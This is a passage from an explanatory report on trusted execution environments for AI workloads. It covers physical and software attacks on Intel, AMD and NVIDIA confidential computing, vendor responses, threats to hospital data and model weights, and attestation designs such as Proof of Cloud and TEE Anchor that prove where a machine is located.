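Intel (2025) said that the first two attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, citing a 2021 paper in which it had said the same. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Its announcement on TEE.fail did not change this position. AMD took a similar position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

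Intel pointed to a partial defence, an optional mode in its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that checks the integrity of memory. This can help against the redirected addresses in Battering RAM, but it is unlikely to stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only observe memory traffic and leave the memory unaltered. SecurityWeek reported that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw behind Battering RAM, and that the researchers had published everything needed to build the board.

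The researchers reply that people use TEEs in the situations the vendors exclude. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications adopt TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the vendors rely on the operator for physical security. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access.

The vendors are right that they disclosed the limit in advance, but they did so in technical papers. A hospital told that "not even the cloud provider" can see its records would be unlikely to guess that the promise doesn't cover the provider's own maintenance staff. Anyone who sells a joint service on this hardware should state this limit in the contract.

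### How likely is an attack?

A large cloud provider has little reason to attack its customers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the damage to the provider's reputation and future revenue would far outweigh any gain. This is convincing for the company as a whole, but less so for an individual employee or for a government that can give the company orders. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance as possible attackers, and says that the attack leaves no trace. Nobody can therefore be sure whether it has happened, or how often.

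Physical security at the data centre also doesn't protect a customer whose software accepts any genuine Intel processor. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and redirect the customer's connection to a fake TEE. Redirecting the connection requires some control over the network or the service, but the attacker never has to enter the provider's building.

Small and anonymous hosts are a much greater risk. Many blockchain services let any computer join if its attestation succeeds, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The owner has unlimited time alone with the machine and may have no reputation to lose. A customer who rents cheap GPUs from an unknown firm faces much the same risk, and a hospital shouldn't send its records to such a firm just because attestation succeeds.

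A customer that runs a developer's secret model in its own data centre, such as a bank, has the best opportunity for a physical attack. The bank can keep the server for years, and nobody from the developer watches it. Stealing weights that cost millions to train would easily justify spending $1,000 on equipment. Deliberate theft by a regulated bank seems unlikely because it has a lot to lose if someone finds out. But a single dishonest employee may be able to carry out the theft, and some customers operate in countries where the developer could never enforce the contract.

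The GPU is harder to attack because its memory sits in the same package as the processor, under protective layers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) excludes physical probing of this memory from its threat model and notes that probing could easily destroy the chip. A thief wouldn't need to attack the GPU, however, because the confidential virtual machine on the main processor handles the weights before they reach it. A thief could also use a forged attestation report to get the key directly from the developer's key service.

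### Proving where the machine is

Until processors can better resist physical attacks, the practical defence is to keep attackers away from the machine and prove to customers that it is protected in this way. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the processor but not the building that houses them. Two recent designs also identify the building.

#### Proof of Cloud

*Proof of Cloud* relies on the trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip that Perun uses to check a machine's operating system. The cloud provider issues certificates for the TPMs in its own servers. The protected virtual machine presents two reports, one from the TEE and one from the TPM, and the customer's verifier checks that both describe the same start-up and come from the same physical machine. This check is meant to stop an attacker from combining a TEE report from one computer with a TPM report from another.

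In one form of the design, the customer rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine and uses a virtual TPM that the provider's software supplies. In the other, the customer rents a whole server and can also verify that nobody has altered the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on whole servers in Google's cloud with Intel TDX, and proved formally that the protocol holds even if all of the host's software is malicious. They say it doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, whose reports don't record what the machine loads after launch.

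The customer must now trust the provider to guard its buildings and to certify only its own machines, although trusted execution environments were supposed to make trusting the host unnecessary. The customer must also trust the TPM, which has had flaws. But the customer still doesn't have to trust the host's software or every administrator with a password, and if the link to the TPM fails, ordinary attestation still applies.

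Rezabek and colleagues describe the data centre as a disinterested third party. That description fits a hospital and a drug company renting from a large cloud, but not the secret test of Gemini, in which Google both owned the model and hosted the test.

#### TEE Anchor

*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026 by Ao Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany, needs no TPM. Every processor with a TEE has a unique chip number. The organisation that manages a server reads this number from evidence the chip vendor has signed, and issues a certificate for it. A customer carries out normal attestation, then checks that the organisation has certified the chip number in the report.

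This defeats an attacker who extracts a key at home, because the key's Intel certificate contains the number of the attacker's own chip, which the organisation has never certified. If someone breaks into a server or it leaves the organisation, the organisation can revoke the server's certificate at once without waiting for the chip maker.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. For comparison, Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. These delays are trivial for a training job that runs for hours, but they could matter to a service that starts a new TEE for each request.

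TEE Anchor adds one organisation to the trusted parties, and its guarantee depends on that organisation's physical security. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. If a technician there extracted a key from a certified server, forged reports would contain the right chip number and pass verification from anywhere until somebody noticed. A previous owner could have extracted a key before selling the server, so the paper suggests resetting the machine's attestation data when it arrives. Proof of Cloud should be harder to fool this way, because the attacker would also need a matching report from the provider's TPM.

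Neither design helps a developer whose model runs at a bank. The bank can certify its own servers, but the developer already knows where they are and is worried about the bank's staff. The developer would need a third party to guard the machine, perhaps in a locked cage at a neutral data centre, but the bank might then object to its records leaving its premises.

#### Other ways to vouch for a machine

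Sakurai compares several alternatives. A registered cloud provider can sign reports with AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD has linked to that provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign a statement about it, much as in TEE Anchor. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, keeps a public registry of chips and their locations.

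| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Whom the customer also has to trust | TEEs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider, through its TPMs | The provider's physical security and certificates, and the TPM | Intel TDX so far |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation that manages servers | That organisation's physical security and certificates | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA |
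| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | The provider's physical security | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The server's owner | The owner's physical security and certificates | SGX and TDX |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | A majority of them, and the evidence they accept | Machines whose chip number its members have registered |

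The Alliance is the slowest method, because registration requires a vote and can involve a physical visit. It is also the only one in the table that doesn't depend on a single organisation's claims about its own premises, so it may suit parties who share no trusted provider. Apple's ledger of Google's servers follows a similar principle.

### Attacks that need only software

A host can also attack without opening the case, and here the vendors do accept responsibility and issue fixes. Gu, Valdez and colleagues list four studies of Intel TDX from 2023 to 2026, including a security review by Google and the attacks TDXdown, TDXploit and TELESCOPE. Broadly, the attacks let a malicious host infer secrets by running protected code in very small steps or by watching the processor's cache and performance counters. Gu, Valdez and colleagues say that such flaws require prompt firmware and microcode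 updates. The data owner and the model owner should therefore release keys only to machines with current versions, a condition that was switched off in the example policy in NIST's draft guidance.

Researchers keep finding new side channels in older technology too. *UncoreBleed* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in SGX. Earlier work had claimed that SGX switches off the processor's performance counters to prevent such leaks. The attack uses counters outside the processor cores, which researchers had not fully examined.

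Attackers can also exploit deterministic encryption on AMD servers without an interposer. In the 2025 Heracles attack, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used a malicious hypervisor to move encrypted memory from place to place and compare the resulting ciphertexts, which let them recover cryptographic keys and passwords. On Zen 5, AMD has added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which should make such attacks much harder. TEE.fail bypassed this feature by reading the encrypted data directly from the memory wires.

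The most serious result of 2026 is a software-only attack on AMD's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described it in May for EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then extracted the secret seed that the chip uses to derive its attestation keys. A host could presumably use the seed to forge reports that show fully updated firmware, as the paper's title suggests. Until AMD can show that it has fixed the vulnerability, a cautious customer should refuse reports from Milan processors. Certificates for chip numbers wouldn't help if the cloud provider's own administrator were the attacker, since the seed would belong to a certified machine.

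#### Gaps in NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

NVIDIA publishes little about how its confidential GPUs work, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's design by watching its drivers. They found most of the design sound. An administrator on the host could read meaningful values from 7.94% of the GPU's control addresses with confidential mode off, and from 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, with it on. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those 1,042 addresses do.

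Researchers found weaknesses in the signals around the data. The main processor and the GPU exchange commands through memory that the host can read. The contents of the commands are encrypted, but the labels that show their position in the queue are not. A malicious host could follow the GPU's activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, so their timing reveals something about their size. The host could also tamper with the signal that the GPU has finished erasing old data, because that signal is unprotected.

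None of these findings gives the host a direct way to read prompts or weights. Dropped or repeated commands could matter more to an auditor, who needs to know that the agreed computation ran in full. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue labels, disguising the timing and protecting the completion signals. It couldn't determine how well the GPU protects the main route for user data and model weights, because the NVIDIA software that controls this route is closed source.
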